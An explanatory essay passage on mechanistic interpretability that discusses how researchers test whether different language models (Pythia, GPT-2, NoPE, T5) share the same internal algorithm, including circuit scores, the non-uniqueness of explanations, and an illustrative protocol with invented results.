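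For each step, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect came from heads of the expected type. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on an altered sentence, lets the change reach only chosen later components, and measures how the model's preference for "Mary" changes. The score for a step is

(total effect of heads of the expected type) / (total effect of all heads that could contribute)

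Suppose two S-inhibition heads affect the preference through the name movers by 0.9 and 0.3, and all other earlier heads together affect it by 0.8. The score for that step is 1.2/2.0, or 60%.

Once the circuit had formed, the three scores stayed fairly stable for the rest of training, even when individual heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They were also high in the larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The 70-million-parameter model wasn't part of this test because it never learned the task.

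Tigges and colleagues therefore established that the algorithm was the same by checking that the same types of head still passed information to one another in the same order. They used attention to recognize some types, such as heads that attend to repeated tokens, but they didn't match attention maps between models or training stages. This let them compare models with different numbers of heads. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, with more heads sharing each role, which would have appeared as a difference in a one-to-one comparison of maps.

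The scores can miss differences between models. At a score of 50%, half the measured effect comes from heads outside the expected types, which may be doing something else. The scores also measure the size of each effect but not its direction, so they can't distinguish a head that helps from one that does equal harm. This matters for copy suppression heads, which help with this task in Pythia but lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small. The Pythia models also differed from each other in smaller ways. Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model didn't use duplicate-token heads, one of the types that detect repeated names. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may give different results.

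Sun and Toneva compared Pythia and GPT-2 on the same task without specifying an algorithm. They made variants of each model by changing parts outside the circuit it uses for the task, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. Then they checked whether each model's hidden vectors were closer to its own variant's or to the other model's. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if this happens half the time, as it would by chance.

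The average was 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits the differences earlier researchers had found between the two families' circuits. But models in one family also share training data, which could make their hidden vectors more alike regardless of the algorithm. The method also depends on finding the right circuit first, because changing a part that matters could change the algorithm.

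### How many explanations fit one network?

These tests would be easier to interpret if only one algorithm could pass them for a given model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether this is true for networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

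The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of 45,543. They also tried the swap test with two candidate algorithms, and both passed perfectly. They found 159 ways in total to locate the two algorithms in the network.

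As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the problem for anyone asking whether two models share an algorithm, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two explanations. Here, location is an implementation detail. The more serious problem is that two different algorithms passed the swap test on one network. If two models both pass the test for algorithm X, both might also pass it for algorithm Y, and the result wouldn't show which one they use. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large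 language models may behave differently from these tiny networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show that it does.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues also describe a pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the model. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

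Researchers have already used this argument to defend distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues had warned that its swaps can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a false picture of how the model works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still predicts the model's behaviour and gives a way to change it. They also argued that a swap can be faithful even if it uses directions that later layers partly ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that using such directions isn't always a problem, but they consider an explanation unfaithful if it joins two causally unrelated directions.

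*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring explanations to describe real structure inside the model. On this view, a rule that helps people predict the model's behavior may still be wrong about how the model works.

The pragmatic view is reasonable if the goal is to learn about a large model by studying a small one. An explanation of the small model then needs to predict correctly how the large one responds to changes and where it fails. These predictions have to cover unfamiliar inputs and interventions, because models with different algorithms can give the same answers on familiar inputs. Researchers should also test at least one rival algorithm that makes different predictions. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the models passed because they use the proposed algorithm or because the test was too easy.

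### A protocol for comparing NoPE and T5

A researcher could combine these tests to find out whether NoPE and T5 models share an algorithm. In this illustration, all the results are invented. Suppose the researcher trains five runs of each model to copy lists of up to 20 words, with no word repeated in a list. There are at least two ways to do this:

- **Look-up:** record next to each word which word came before it, then find the word that followed the last one copied.
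- **Counting:** count the words copied so far, then go to the next place in the list.

For the list "red blue green grey pink", both methods give "blue" after the model has copied "red".

The researcher first has to choose how much detail the definition of an algorithm includes. Here, two models share an algorithm if both look up or both count, however they represent position. A stricter definition that included how position enters the attention scores would make T5 and NoPE different by definition, because T5 adds a learned bias to the scores and NoPE doesn't.

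The next step is to match heads in both directions, allowing matches from any layer, because a T5 model could have a previous-token head in its first layer but a NoPE model couldn't. Suppose the average distance between matched heads is 0.11 bits between the two kinds of model, 0.08 between runs of the same kind (the seed baseline) and 0.38 for random maps with similar attention sinks (the random baseline). The two kinds of model are then (0.11 − 0.08)/(0.38 − 0.08), or 10%, of the way from the seed baseline to the random baseline.

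The researcher then removes the matched heads and, as a control, random heads from the same layers, using lists that played no part in the matching:

| Copying accuracy | NoPE | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact model** | 99% | 99% |
| **Random heads removed** | 96% | 97% |
| **Matched heads removed** | 34% | 41% |

These results would show that both models depend on the matched heads. If T5's accuracy had fallen only to 94%, the researcher would also remove other heads with similar attention, in case one of them had compensated for the removal.

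The researcher can alter the position signal by inserting two unrelated words before the copy begins, so that the list is followed by "sun tea red". A model that looks up should still continue with "blue". A model that counts should count three words since the end of the list and answer with the list's fourth word, "grey".

The researcher can also alter position inside the model by shifting the attention of the matched previous-token heads one token further back. The heads then record each word next to the word two places after it, so a model that uses lookup should skip from "red" to "green". T5's learned biases are worth shifting separately. If that has no effect but shifting the attention does, the head doesn't rely on its bias to find the previous token, and may work more like a NoPE head.

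Finally, the researcher tests lists of 21 to 40 words and lists with repeated words. A model that uses look-up should make errors after a repeated word, because two different words may follow it. A model that counts should handle repeats but may fail beyond the 20th place, which it never had to reach in training.

The researcher should write down how to interpret each result before running the tests:

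| Test | Evidence for a shared algorithm | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched heads** | Distances between models are within the range between seeds | Distances are well outside that range |
| **Removing heads** | Both models fail on the same lists, far more often than after random removals | Only one model fails, even without its backup heads |
| **Extra words** | Both answer "blue", or both answer "grey" | One answers "blue" and the other "grey" |
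| **Shifted attention** | Both skip to "green", or neither does | Only one skips to "green" |
| **Longer lists and repeats** | Errors are as similar between models as between seeds | Errors are clearly less similar |

The attention distances should count least as evidence for or against a shared algorithm, since heads with matching maps can do opposite things and accurate models can have different attention patterns. The extra-word test should count most, because the two algorithms would give different answers. Any model could fail on an unfamiliar input, but that alone would rarely lead both models to choose "grey" on one list and the corresponding word on many others.

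Before relying on the protocol, the researcher should check how often it wrongly matches a model built to look up with one built to count. Runs of the same kind of model may also use different algorithms. If three NoPE runs look up and two count, NoPE has no single algorithm for this task, and the researcher can only say which runs match each other.
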